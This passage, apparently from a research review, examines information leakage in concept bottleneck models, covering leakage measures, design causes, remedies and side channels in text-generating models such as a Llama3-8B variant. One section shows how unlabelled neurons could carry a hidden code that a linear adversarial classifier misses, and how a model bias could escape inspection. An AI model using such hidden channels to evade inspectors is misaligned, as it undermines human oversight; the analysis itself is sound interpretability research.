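Here I(a; b) is the number of bits by which learning b reduces the uncertainty about a. Dividing by H(y) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The score for a whole model is the average over its concepts. In the coin example, the true concept gives no information about the label and the encoder's score gives one bit, so CTL is 1, its maximum.

This difference is not quite the same quantity as I(y; ĉ | c). By the chain rule of information theory,

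I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

The last term is the information the true concept would still add once the score is known. It is zero when the score always identifies the concept, as in the coin example. When the encoder often gets the concept wrong, this term can cancel real leakage, so a low CTL indicates little leakage only if concept accuracy is high. Parisini and colleagues count a negative difference as zero and interpret it as a sign of poor concept learning.

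The interconcept leakage score compares how much two of the encoder's scores have in common with how much the two true concepts have in common:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Some overlap is normal, since restaurants with good food may also tend to have good service, and the second term subtracts it. But the remaining overlap may have nothing to do with the concepts. Suppose the coin model has a second concept, "quiet room", whose score also varies with the coin. If each concept is present in half of the reviews, independently of the other, ICL rises from 0 to 0.5 because both scores depend on the coin, even though neither contains information about the other concept.

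To validate the measures, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that looked the same by ordinary standards. In one pair, trained on pictures of simple objects in coloured rooms, both models predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate than a label predictor trained on true concepts. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models, which concept accuracy could not do. Both measures also stayed close to zero for models with hard scores and independent training. An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others, gave clearly positive values even for these models.

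The third test compared many models on eight datasets to see whether those with more measured leakage also lost more accuracy under this replacement. The correlations for CTL ran from 0.49 to 0.84 and were statistically significant on every dataset. Those for ICL ran from 0.41 to 0.86 and were significant on five. Those for the older measure ran from −0.06 to 0.82. The lowest figures all come from photographs of skin lesions, a realistic medical task, where a correlation of 0.49 means that CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy loss between models. Accuracy loss is also an imperfect check on the measures because, as Parisini and colleagues note, a bad response to interventions proves leakage, but a good one does not rule it out. The data were all images or tables of numbers, so the measures have not yet been shown to be as reliable on text.

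### Design choices that raise leakage

Parisini and colleagues used these measures to track leakage as they varied one design choice at a time. Leakage rose when joint training gave little weight to concept errors (a small λ in the notation of Koh and colleagues). Increasing λ reduced leakage, but never to zero. Above a certain value, often around 10, the models learned the task badly or leakage rose again.

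The form of the scores mattered as well. Logits, the unbounded numbers that a model converts into probabilities, leaked more than the probabilities themselves, and a larger λ helped less. A yes-or-no concept needs one bit, and a joint model tends to use whatever room remains for the label. (Concept embeddings, which represent each concept by a whole vector, offer far more room.)

Incomplete lists of concepts raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts record this. If the input contains some trace of the spread, joint training can encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

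Parisini and colleagues found that a label predictor that is too simple also causes leakage, even though it is less able than a powerful one to decode fine differences between scores. Suppose quiet counts in favour of a restaurant but against a bar. Most designs use a linear layer because its weights are readable, but it has only one weight for "quiet room", so it cannot represent this rule. Joint training can compensate by raising the "quiet room" score for quiet restaurants and lowering it for quiet bars, but then the score no longer measures noise. In their experiments, using a linear label predictor on a nonlinear task raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons, and strong concept supervision generally did not make up for it.

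Designers can check for two of these causes before building the model by training several label predictors on the true concepts alone. If a flexible predictor succeeds and a linear one fails, the linear layer is too simple. If even the flexible one fails, the list of concepts is incomplete. Parisini and colleagues advise against using a concept-based model for such a task unless more concepts are added.

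### Why accurate scores do not make a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this extra information to the training objective. The objective rewards a neuron for containing enough information to predict its concept but does not penalise it for containing more. In the extreme case, a neuron could encode the whole input and still satisfy the objective perfectly. In statistical terms, the objective requires the neuron to be a sufficient summary, meaning that it keeps everything relevant to the concept, but does not require it to be minimal, meaning that it keeps nothing else.

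To measure the excess, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of the images out of the list of concepts, then tested how much the concept neurons reduced the uncertainty about an omitted property beyond what the true concepts already revealed. This is the conditional information from the coin example, with the omitted property in place of the label. On MPI3D, a collection of images of simple objects, the concept neurons removed 28% of the uncertainty about an omitted property related to the task, compared with 35% for the corresponding layer of an ordinary network. The concept neurons also removed 7% of the uncertainty about a property unrelated to the task, and 21% on Shapes3D, a similar collection. Training to predict the label cannot explain this unrelated information, which remains because training did not penalize the encoder for keeping it.

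Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, discourages neurons from carrying information beyond the concept. A second component tries to predict each neuron's activation from the true concept, and training penalises the difference between the predicted and actual activations. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is fixed at 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The training objective thus has three terms, for the label, the concepts and this penalty, which is weighted by a factor γ.

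In the coin example, the penalty would pull the scores for heads and tails towards the same target. Almudévar and colleagues also add random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, to every activation. Before conversion to probabilities, the scores of 0.90 and 0.80 are about 2.2 and 1.4. With this noise, the two values overlap so much that a label predictor could tell heads from tails only about 66% of the time, even before the penalty moves them closer.

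The table below compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with one that has the strongest penalty. Leakage is the average share of uncertainty about hidden, task-relevant properties that the concept scores remove.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary (%) | Leakage, penalty (%) | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
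| CIFAR-10 (photographs, ten classes) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On the two artificial collections, the penalty removed the leakage and most of the label accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues do not regard this loss as a defect. The concepts they left in the list provide little information about the label, so the ordinary model's near-perfect accuracy must have come from the hidden properties. The penalty was less effective on the photographs, and on CIFAR-10 it lowered label accuracy by more than three points while removing almost none of the measured leakage. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any of the collections.

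A model's predictions can depend on leaked information even when average leakage is close to zero. On Shapes3D, the weakest penalty cut leakage to 2.5%, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The next-weakest cut leakage to 0.2%, and accuracy fell to 32%.

### Hard scores, independent training and penalties on text

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round the concept scores. Lockhart and colleagues tested this on artificial datasets in which the concepts carry no information about the label, so accuracy should be about 50%. Soft scores still gave high accuracy, while rounded scores brought it down to the expected level. Rounding also discards information about the encoder's uncertainty, but running the encoder several times can recover some of it. Lockhart and colleagues did this with different neurons randomly switched off each time, then averaged the rounded scores. This raised accuracy on data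 with ambiguous concepts and kept it near 50% where the concepts were useless. Averaging the soft scores instead brought the leakage back.

A hard score can leak only through its mistakes, because a score that is always correct just repeats the true concept. If the encoder marks service as good whenever a review names a certain restaurant chain, regardless of the actual service, the hard score contains information about the chain. This kind of leakage lowers concept accuracy, so people can find it by checking the scores against human labels.

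Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless hard concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple data such as the digits. This is not leakage under the formula I(y; ĉ | c), because the true values of those concepts contain the same information. A long list of badly chosen concepts can therefore support accurate predictions without explaining them.

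Rounding the scores lowers accuracy most when the concept list is incomplete. In the experiments of Almudévar and colleagues, two designs built around hard concepts reached about 24% accuracy on MPI3D, where an ordinary bottleneck reached 99.9%. On CIFAR-10 they reached 69% and 62%, compared with 74% for the ordinary bottleneck. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that if soft scores predict the label much better than hard ones, the concepts may be irrelevant to the task, or experts may need to divide them into finer ones.

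With independent training, the concept scores contain exactly as much information about the label as with sequential training, because the encoder is the same. But the label predictor is trained on the true concepts instead of the scores, so it can't learn what the extra decimals mean. In the digits experiment, the concepts were absent from every image, so a label predictor trained this way could only have guessed. When the model is in use, however, the label predictor still receives soft scores, and a difference between 0.90 and 0.80 still changes the total slightly.

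The most direct evidence for text comes from *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau and colleagues, 2026). Their method, f-CBM, adds a leakage penalty to the training objective and uses a KAN layer, which learns a curve for each input instead of a single weight. This flexibility should also help where a linear label predictor would be too simple. They tested f-CBM on DBpedia's encyclopaedia entries and on N24News, a collection of news articles with pictures.

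f-CBM cut leakage on DBpedia by as much as 97% when added to CT-CBM, the design for text by Bhan and colleagues. Accuracy rose by 8.7% on DBpedia and held steady on N24News. When added to an independently trained model, f-CBM reduced leakage by 74% on one dataset and 46% on the other, but accuracy fell by about 2%. Concept predictions improved on N24News but became slightly worse on DBpedia, which Moreau and colleagues take as a sign of tension between the two aims.

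These losses in accuracy are much smaller than those on MPI3D and Shapes3D, where Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left out properties that the task needed. Concepts chosen for encyclopaedia entries probably cover most of what separates one class from another, so a model loses little accuracy when it can use only those concepts. The improvement on CT-CBM also shows that leakage does not always increase accuracy. However, the reductions are relative, so a 97% cut gives little indication of how many bits of information remain.

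### Concept labels from foundation models

The experiments with artificial data have exact concept labels, but classifiers for text and photographs increasingly get theirs from foundation models, which are large, broadly trained models that others adapt to their own tasks. Debole and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers of this kind in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They found that the bottleneck contained stylistic information about the final labels, beyond the concepts it was supposed to contain. They also observed that most papers on such classifiers do not examine the quality of the concepts.

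Measuring accuracy on the final task can't replace such an examination. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which researchers shuffled the concept labels so that they no longer matched the images. A model that relies on its concepts should then do no better than chance. Models with hard scores fell to chance or close to it, but a "label-free" model remained almost as accurate as before. That model's concept labels come from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. Supplying the true concepts also sharply lowered its accuracy, but raised the accuracy of the others.

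Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, give an algebraic reason. In many of these designs a matrix W_c turns the vector f(x) for an image into concept scores, and a second matrix W_f turns the scores into a label. The prediction is

W_f · W_c · f(x) = W · f(x)

which is the same as a single linear classifier that works directly on the image's vector. With enough concepts, the label predictor can undo whatever the concept layer did. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan" and, separately, with terms from Roman law. Accuracy on photographs from 100 classes stayed above 85% either way.

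They solve this by putting a nonlinear step in the concept encoder, so that the two matrices no longer merge into one. This rules out the algebraic shortcut, but the encoder can still pass on more than its concepts, as the digits experiment showed. In text classifiers, the shortcut depends on the number of concepts. Reducing a hidden state with hundreds of dimensions to ten concept scores discards most of it. Sun and colleagues use up to 476 concepts, which discards much less, but they also set negative activations to zero, which is a nonlinear step.

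A stronger annotator would solve only part of the problem. Its labels would match the meanings of the concept names more closely, and a capable model can also suggest concepts that the designers missed. Both should reduce leakage caused by bad labels or an incomplete concept list. But even when the labels are correct, the encoder can still put extra information into the concept scores. In the coin example, the labels are perfect and a full bit leaks. Annotation errors also don't explain the leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments on artificial data, because those concept labels followed from the way the images were made.

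A weak annotator also makes leakage harder to detect. If a language model lets the general tone of a review influence its answer about the service, the encoder learns to do the same. The scores then appear free of leakage when compared with the language model's labels. Parisini and colleagues recommend testing label-free designs on data that people have annotated, where the leakage would show.

### Benign leakage, for users and for inspectors

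Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage as necessary when concepts are incomplete, states precisely which kind he means. He divides the representation of each concept i into a part C̄ᵢ, which an intervention changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. X is the input, Y the label, C the list of true concepts, Ĉ the model's representations, and the subscript −i stands for all concepts except i. The leakage is benign under two conditions:

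- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals contain everything in the input that helps to predict the label and that the concepts leave out.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that an intervention changes contributes as much to the label as the true concept does.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the model's error on the label after all concepts are set to their true values. The term rewards a model for making good use of corrections and for storing the remaining information where corrections do not erase it. He proves that minimising the term achieves sufficiency under suitable assumptions. For localization, he hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using a corrected concept directly is simpler than storing a second copy of it elsewhere.

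His main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compares two independently trained models, a leaky one with 500 unlabelled activations beside the 22 concepts and one with only the concepts. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, and the concept-only model identified 47.6%. They predicted the concepts almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939 respectively. The leaky model also gained more from corrections overall.

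Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the five largest weights for each species. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models that differed only in their random starting point. Without the extra training term, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that, by the usual measures, it is unclear in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable.

This is a convincing case for someone who wants to identify birds and correct the model's mistakes, since the alternative is wrong more than half the time. The evidence is weaker on what the predictions depend on. The leaky model's 26-point advantage has to come from information outside the 22 concepts, and comparing the five largest weights shows little of it, because hundreds of small weights can together decide many predictions.

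In the coin example, suppose the "good food" score is clean and a residual encodes the coin. The residual contains the one bit about the label that the concept omits, so the leakage is sufficient. Neither the concept nor its score contributes anything to the label, so the leakage is also localized. This makes it benign by definition, and the model reaches 100% accuracy instead of the 50% it would get without leakage. Someone inspecting the score learns correctly whether the food is good, but that has no effect on the output.

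Sufficiency requires keeping any information that helps predict the label, whether or not it is a good reason for the prediction. If one restaurant chain gets higher ratings in the training data, the chain's name helps predict the label, but none of the concepts covers it. A model with sufficient leakage must then preserve the name in the residual.

Espinosa Zarlenga sets such shortcuts aside, but he does answer the complaint that readers cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning. He replies that no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions when its concept list is incomplete, so the limitation is not specific to leaky models. His point holds for the true label, which depends on things the list omits, but not for the model's prediction. If a model has hard scores and no residual, its prediction follows from the listed scores alone, and a reader can recompute it by hand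 even if the model is often wrong. The reader still cannot see why the encoder gave each score.

When the extra information has its own activations, as in the model with 500 unlabelled ones, an inspector can replace those activations with their averages and count how many predictions change. The count would show how heavily the model relies on the unnamed information, but not what that information is. This test is not possible when a single number mixes the food with the coin.

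## What gets around the concepts when a model must write text?

Most of the text classifiers described so far choose between a few labels. A language model that writes text chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Llama3-8B.

Suppose such a model had four concepts, for world, sports, business and technology news, and computed the score of every token from these alone. "The match ended in a" and "The goalkeeper dived to his" are both about sport, so their concept scores would be nearly identical, and the model would make nearly the same next-word predictions for both. A longer list of concepts would help, but it would have to cover grammar, names and everything in the text so far.

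Generative designs therefore add a side channel. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier example, Concept Bottleneck Generative Models, in which an unlabelled part carries the information that the named concepts leave out. A penalty pushes this part's vectors towards being orthogonal to the concept vectors, so that the two carry different information. This is a weak guarantee, because Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that removing correlations does not remove all shared information.

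### Named and unlabelled neurons in Llama3-8B

Sun and colleagues built a version of their Concept Bottleneck LLM that writes text. The hidden state of Llama3-8B feeds two layers side by side. One has a neuron for each concept, with negative activations set to zero, and the other consists of unlabelled neurons. A final linear layer receives both sets of activations, c and u, and scores every token in the vocabulary:

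token scores = W_c · c + W_u · u

The concepts are much coarser than in the classification version, which used up to 476 concepts. Here they are the class labels of the same four datasets, from two labels for the reviews to 14 for the encyclopaedia entries.

Training minimises the sum of five terms:

L = L_c + L_t + L_d + L_e + λ · R(W_c)

- L_c is the concept neurons' error in identifying the label of the text.
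- L_t is the error in predicting the next token, as in any language model.
- L_d trains an extra linear classifier to identify the label from the unlabelled neurons.
- L_e trains the unlabelled neurons to make that classifier's probabilities as even as possible. With four topics, the ideal is 25% for each.
- R(W_c) penalises the weights that lead from the concept neurons to the tokens, and pushes many of them to zero.

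L_d and L_e make up the adversarial training. The classifier is trained to detect the concepts in the unlabelled neurons, and the unlabelled layer changes until the classifier no longer can. The finished model does not include the classifier.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the concept neurons control the output. They set one neuron to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate RoBERTa classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class. Steerability is the share of texts that the classifier assigned to that class. If the neurons had no effect, a model with four concepts would still succeed a quarter of the time.

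| | SST2 | Yelp | AGnews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Steerability by chance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Steerability without adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Steerability with adversarial training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Concept detection without (%) | 96.8 | 98.3 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| Concept detection with (%) | 96.4 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 99.2 |
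| Perplexity without | 59.2 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Perplexity with | 116.2 | 13.0 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| Perplexity of an ordinary fine-tuned Llama3-8B | 84.7 | 6.6 | 12.5 | 41.5 |

Concept detection accuracy is the share of texts whose most active concept neuron matches the true label. It is nearly the same with and without adversarial training, so it cannot distinguish the two versions on its own. Both come within one percentage point of a Llama3-8B trained only to classify. Without adversarial training, the "sports" neuron correctly detects that a text is about sport but has little influence on the next word.

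This can happen because both layers read the same hidden state, which contains the topic, so the final layer can take the topic from either one. The token error is the same in both cases. R even encourages the use of the unlabelled neurons, because it penalises large weights only on the concept neurons. Adversarial training removes the topic from the unlabelled neurons, so the final layer has to get it from the concept neurons.

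Sun and colleagues describe steerability without adversarial training as close to that of random generation. This is fair for the film reviews, but steerability was twice the chance rate on the news items and almost three times the chance rate on the encyclopaedia entries. The concept neurons had some influence on the text in those two cases, though far less than one would expect from their detection accuracy.

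Perplexity measures how badly another model, here the original Llama3-8B, predicts the generated text, so fluent text usually scores low. Adversarial training raised perplexity only slightly on three datasets but nearly doubled it on the film reviews. Sun and colleagues consider small differences unimportant, since text that isn't fluent can quickly reach a perplexity of about 500.

Steerability ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 with Llama2-13B as the underlying model. With Mistral-7B, it was between 0.82 and 0.85 on three datasets but only 0.62 on the news items. Sun and colleagues don't report results for these two models without adversarial training, so the size of its effect is known only for Llama3-8B.

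They also trained a chatbot with four concept neurons. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the reply benign or toxic. The chatbot identified harmful requests with 99.96% accuracy, and its steerability was 0.91. Detection and control are separate, so an operator who sees the "harmful request" neuron activate still has to set the reply neurons. The operator can also use the reply neurons to make the replies toxic.

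### What the adversarial classifier can miss

The classifier is linear, so it detects only information that a weighted sum of the activations can reveal. The final layer is also linear, but it converts its scores into probabilities over many tokens, which lets it use patterns that the classifier cannot detect. Suppose two unlabelled neurons, A and B, are each either +1 or −1, and the model has to choose between four words.

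| Neuron A | Neuron B | Word with the highest score | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | goal | Sport |
| −1 | −1 | match | Sport |
| +1 | −1 | shares | Business |
| −1 | +1 | profit | Business |

The final layer can produce this table with weights of 3 and 3 for "goal", −3 and −3 for "match", 3 and −3 for "shares", and −3 and 3 for "profit". In each row, one word scores 6 and the others score 0 or less, so that word gets a probability of more than 99%. The topic depends on whether the two neurons have the same sign. But if all four rows are equally common, each neuron averages zero for both topics, and a linear classifier trained to minimise L_d can do no better than give each topic 50%. By the standard of the adversarial training, this is a complete success, although the unlabelled neurons alone determine the topic.

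The example shows that such a code is possible, but Llama3-8B may not have learned one. The rise in steerability suggests that the concept neurons gained influence. However, an activation of 100 may be far above the values they reach on ordinary text, so the test shows that strongly activating them can change the output, but doesn't measure how much they normally contribute. Training a new, nonlinear classifier on the unlabelled neurons of the finished model would be a more direct check.

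Adversarial training also covers only the listed concepts. Suppose the news model has learned to write favourably about one company. None of its four topics covers this, so the classifier isn't trained to detect it. Meanwhile, L_t rewards the unlabelled neurons for carrying any information that helps predict the next word. An inspector would correctly read "business" from the concept neurons but learn nothing about the company.

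Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, distinguish whether a side channel contains concept information from how much the model relies on the channel. Removing concept information does not reduce the model's reliance on the channel for other information. To measure reliance, they run the model twice on each input, once normally and once with the side channel replaced by a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same.

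The tests used photographs of faces and a task that asks for the sum of two handwritten digits. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even when the digits named in the concepts were enough to work out the sum without the side channel. Adding a penalty for relying on the side channel raised the scores. In one model that judged whether a face was young, the penalty shifted the largest weights from unlabelled neurons to concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

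*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead randomly switches off the entire side channel during training, so the model learns to use it only when the concepts are not enough. In Debot and Marra's comparison on the face photographs, this raised independence less than their own penalty did.

Neither remedy can do much in a text generator with a short list of concepts. If its unlabelled neurons were fixed at their averages, the news model would have to choose every word using only four numbers. A low independence score would therefore be normal for such a model, and we could not tell from it whether the side channel carries grammar or a bias towards one company.

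Espinosa Zarlenga's extra training term rewards a model for making good use of corrected concepts, but it leaves the side channel in place, so other information can still influence the output. The term works even when no other part of the training objective ties a neuron to a concept. He chose 22 neurons in an ordinary bird classifier and, during training, set them to the true values of 22 concepts. The classifier became responsive to corrections, and the neurons' own activations came to predict the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

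### Concepts represented as vectors

Concept embedding models can pass extra information to the label predictor without a separate group of unlabelled neurons. The predictor receives a vector for each concept, mixed from a "present" and an "absent" version according to the predicted probability p that the concept is present. Parisini and colleagues point out that training supervises only p. It must be possible to compute p from the vectors, but they can otherwise contain any amount of information about the input. Debot and Marra therefore count the vectors as a side channel.

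Several of Parisini and colleagues' findings show that the models use this freedom. The vectors for a single concept cluster by final label. Label accuracy rises with the amount of information about the label in the vectors, but not with concept accuracy. On the bird photographs, removing up to 90% of the concepts leaves label accuracy essentially unchanged, which would be hard to explain if the predictions depended on what the concepts mean.

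Stronger concept supervision makes the problem harder to see. It reduces leakage in the probabilities, as it does in ordinary bottleneck models, but the vectors then contain more information about the other concepts. Someone who checks only the probabilities would see an improvement, even though the label predictor uses the vectors.

Almudévar and colleagues also compared these models with others, with mixed results. On the MPI3D images, the concept vectors removed 43% of the uncertainty about omitted properties relevant to the task, compared with 28% for ordinary concept scores and 35% for a network without concepts. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 27%, 19% and 20%. On the other three collections, the concept vectors retained about as much of this information as the ordinary scores. A vector's extra capacity makes leakage possible, but the amount depends on the data and the task.

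Good responses to corrections are weaker evidence than they seem that a concept embedding model reasons from its concepts. These models train with random corrections, each of which selects the vector that matches the true concept. The model can therefore learn to put more information about the label into the matching vector than into the other one. A correction then improves the prediction partly by selecting the more informative vector. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it on two of five datasets, including the bird photographs.

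De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, adapted the design to text. A large language model, Mixtral 8x7B, supplies a vector for the whole text, from which a smaller network computes one vector per concept. To make the final step readable, De Santis and colleagues turn these vectors into either a logical rule or a linear equation. For class i, the equation is

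ŷᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · ĉⱼ + bᵢ

where ĉⱼ is the score of concept j. This looks like the weighted sum in an ordinary bottleneck model, but the weights and the constant are different for every text, because the model computes them from the concept vectors.

Two restaurant reviews might both score 1 for "good food" and 0 for every other concept, yet the model could give food a weight of 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. A reader could check the arithmetic but would not know why food counted for less in the second review. The reason could be the name of a restaurant chain. The constant bᵢ can also produce a positive prediction even when every concept score is zero, which De Santis and colleagues mention as an advantage.

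In the version without human concept labels, Mixtral also decides which concepts are present, and the network that computes the concept vectors learns only from the final labels. Nothing in this training requires a vector to represent the concept it is named after.

The text models matched black-box classifiers on restaurant reviews, drug reviews and other datasets. Since each equation can use anything in the vectors, this accuracy says little about whether the named concepts are sufficient. Debot and Marra's digit task illustrates the danger. There, the models with a readable final step (a logical rule for each input, or one fixed linear layer) were either accurate but completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. (One of them improved after a change to how it learned its rules.)

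De Santis and colleagues also guide text generation with their rules. They put a rule such as "good food and good service mean a good restaurant" into a language model's prompt and ask for a verdict and an explanation that follow it. The model still receives the full review, so the rule is an instruction rather than a bottleneck.

### Passing hidden states through named concepts

*Concept Layers*, a method by Bidusa and Markovitch, has no side channel. It cuts a trained language model in two and inserts a layer that translates each hidden state into concept scores and back again. To get a vector for a concept such as "Nightlife", the method feeds the concept's text through the first part of the model and scales the result to length 1. The matrix M holds these vectors as its rows. A hidden state l then becomes

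M⁺ · M · l

where M · l contains the similarity of l to each concept, and M⁺, the pseudo-inverse of M, turns these similarities back into a hidden state. Only the part of l that some combination of the concept vectors can express gets through. Afterwards, a short training phase adapts the second part of the model to the loss of information.

Bidusa and Markovitch tested this on a small sentence encoder with six layers and 384-dimensional hidden states. A search program chose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories, based on how much the texts differed in their similarity to each. Classifiers trained on the altered encoder's output were about as accurate as those trained on the original's. On Yelp reviews, for example, both were 90.8% accurate. The two classifiers gave the same answer on at least 93% of texts in every dataset.

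The list for Yelp makes these results look less reassuring. It contains "Potato museums", "Veto", "Skateparks" and "Entertainment in Chennai", but no name that describes satisfaction or complaint. Yet the classifier distinguishes favourable reviews from unfavourable ones nine times out of ten. The 100 similarities must therefore contain information about whether a review is favourable that their names do not reveal. A reader may learn that a review is related to nightlife, but not why the classifier labelled it favourable.

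When Bidusa and Markovitch intervened to reduce the "Economy" score, some reviews that complained about prices changed from negative to positive. They gave three examples but did not count how many other reviews changed or measure leakage.

They leave generative models to future work, where the number of concepts would again be a problem. With only 100 concepts, the layer might discard information the model needs to predict the next token, but with 384 independent concepts, M⁺M would leave every hidden state unchanged. Every hidden state would then have a complete description in named concepts, but the layer would no longer restrict what information passes through it.

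### Sentence embeddings as concepts

In Meta's Large Concept Model (2024), the word "concept" has a different meaning. The model writes text by predicting a sequence of vectors, one for each sentence (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, *SONAR-LLM*, 2025). Each vector is a "concept", but it has no fixed name, and a person can read it only after a decoder turns it into a sentence.

The vectors come from *SONAR* (2023), a system with encoders for text and speech and a decoder for text. Its text encoder averages the vectors of a sentence's tokens into one vector, with 1,024 dimensions according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024). *Text Simplification with Sentence Embeddings* (2025) lists three training objectives: translating sentences, restoring damaged ones, and reducing a squared error, which draws together the vectors of sentences that have the same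 meaning in different languages. These objectives reward a vector for containing what the decoder needs, but none directly penalises it for containing more.

A vector can hold far more information than the sentence it decodes to. A sentence of 20 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains at most about 330 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits. Many different vectors must therefore decode to the same sentence, much as 0.97 and 0.90 both round to 1. A model that continues from the vector can use differences between these vectors that a reader of the sentence can't see.

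Training on squared error, one of the two methods used for the Large Concept Model, creates such differences even without a hidden code. Suppose a story could continue equally well with "She accepted the offer" or "She refused the offer". The prediction with the smallest expected error is the average of the two sentence vectors. The decoder must produce one sentence, perhaps the acceptance, but the vector also reflects the refusal. The other method, diffusion, is meant to generate one plausible vector instead of an average.

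Dragunov and colleagues' own model also predicts sentence vectors, but during training a frozen decoder turns each vector into tokens, and the training error measures how well the tokens match the real text. This ties the vector more closely to the sentence a person would read, though it still does not penalise extra content.

These arguments show that a vector can hold more information than its sentence, but not that a trained model uses the extra information. One could test this by decoding each predicted vector into a sentence, encoding the sentence again, and letting the model continue from the new vector. Only the wording would then reach the next step, as in a text bottleneck. If the model wrote equally well and continued in the same way as before, it would not have been relying on anything outside the sentence.

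## Does less or more bypass the named concepts as models grow?

The experiments described so far mostly compare designs at a single model size, so they don't show whether leakage changes as models become more capable. There are reasonable arguments in both directions, and the answer may differ between concept scores, concept embeddings and side channels.

### Why leakage might grow or shrink

A stronger concept encoder detects more in its input, so it can encode more information in each score. In the coin example, a "good food" score that matches the coin in 70% of reviews leaks 0.12 bits out of a possible 1. At 90% it leaks 0.53 bits, and at 99% it leaks 0.92.

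Hard scores leak only through the encoder's mistakes, so a stronger encoder should leak less when it uses them. Greater capability could therefore increase leakage in a model with soft scores but reduce it if the same model's scores were rounded.

Larger models have wider hidden states, which leave room for longer concept embeddings. Almudévar and colleagues note that such richer representations tend to amplify leakage, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) also links leakage to a bottleneck's capacity. But a wider network can also give concepts more distinct directions, so that each concept's score picks up less from its neighbours. A narrow network with more concepts than dimensions must pack them into overlapping directions, an arrangement known as superposition.

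A larger model also learns more facts and patterns that a fixed list of concepts does not cover, and a side channel has to carry them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) includes the hypothesis that concept scores leak extra information because the bottleneck is too small for the information in the input. The proposed remedy is to add unlabelled concepts, which may reduce this leakage but lets the extra information bypass the named concepts. On the other hand, a model that recognises the named concepts more reliably can base more of its predictions on them.

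Both expectations can be right, because the share of information that bypasses the named concepts can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a small model has 4 bits of information about each next token, and 25% of it bypasses the named concepts. If a larger model has 6 bits and 20% bypasses them, the share has fallen, but the amount has risen from 1 bit to 1.2.

### How Steerling-8B divides a hidden state

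The main direct evidence comes from *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which the company Guide Labs trained language models of many sizes with and without a concept layer. The largest, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model that generates text in blocks of 64 masked tokens, filling in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence first and completing each block before moving to the next.

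The concept labels come from an automated system named Atlas. It extracted descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts. A small annotator model then labelled about 11 billion passages. Each label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. People rated how well different names fitted a concept's characteristic words. Names from Atlas averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

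The concept module sits between the last layer of the network and the final linear layer. It divides each hidden state h into three vectors:

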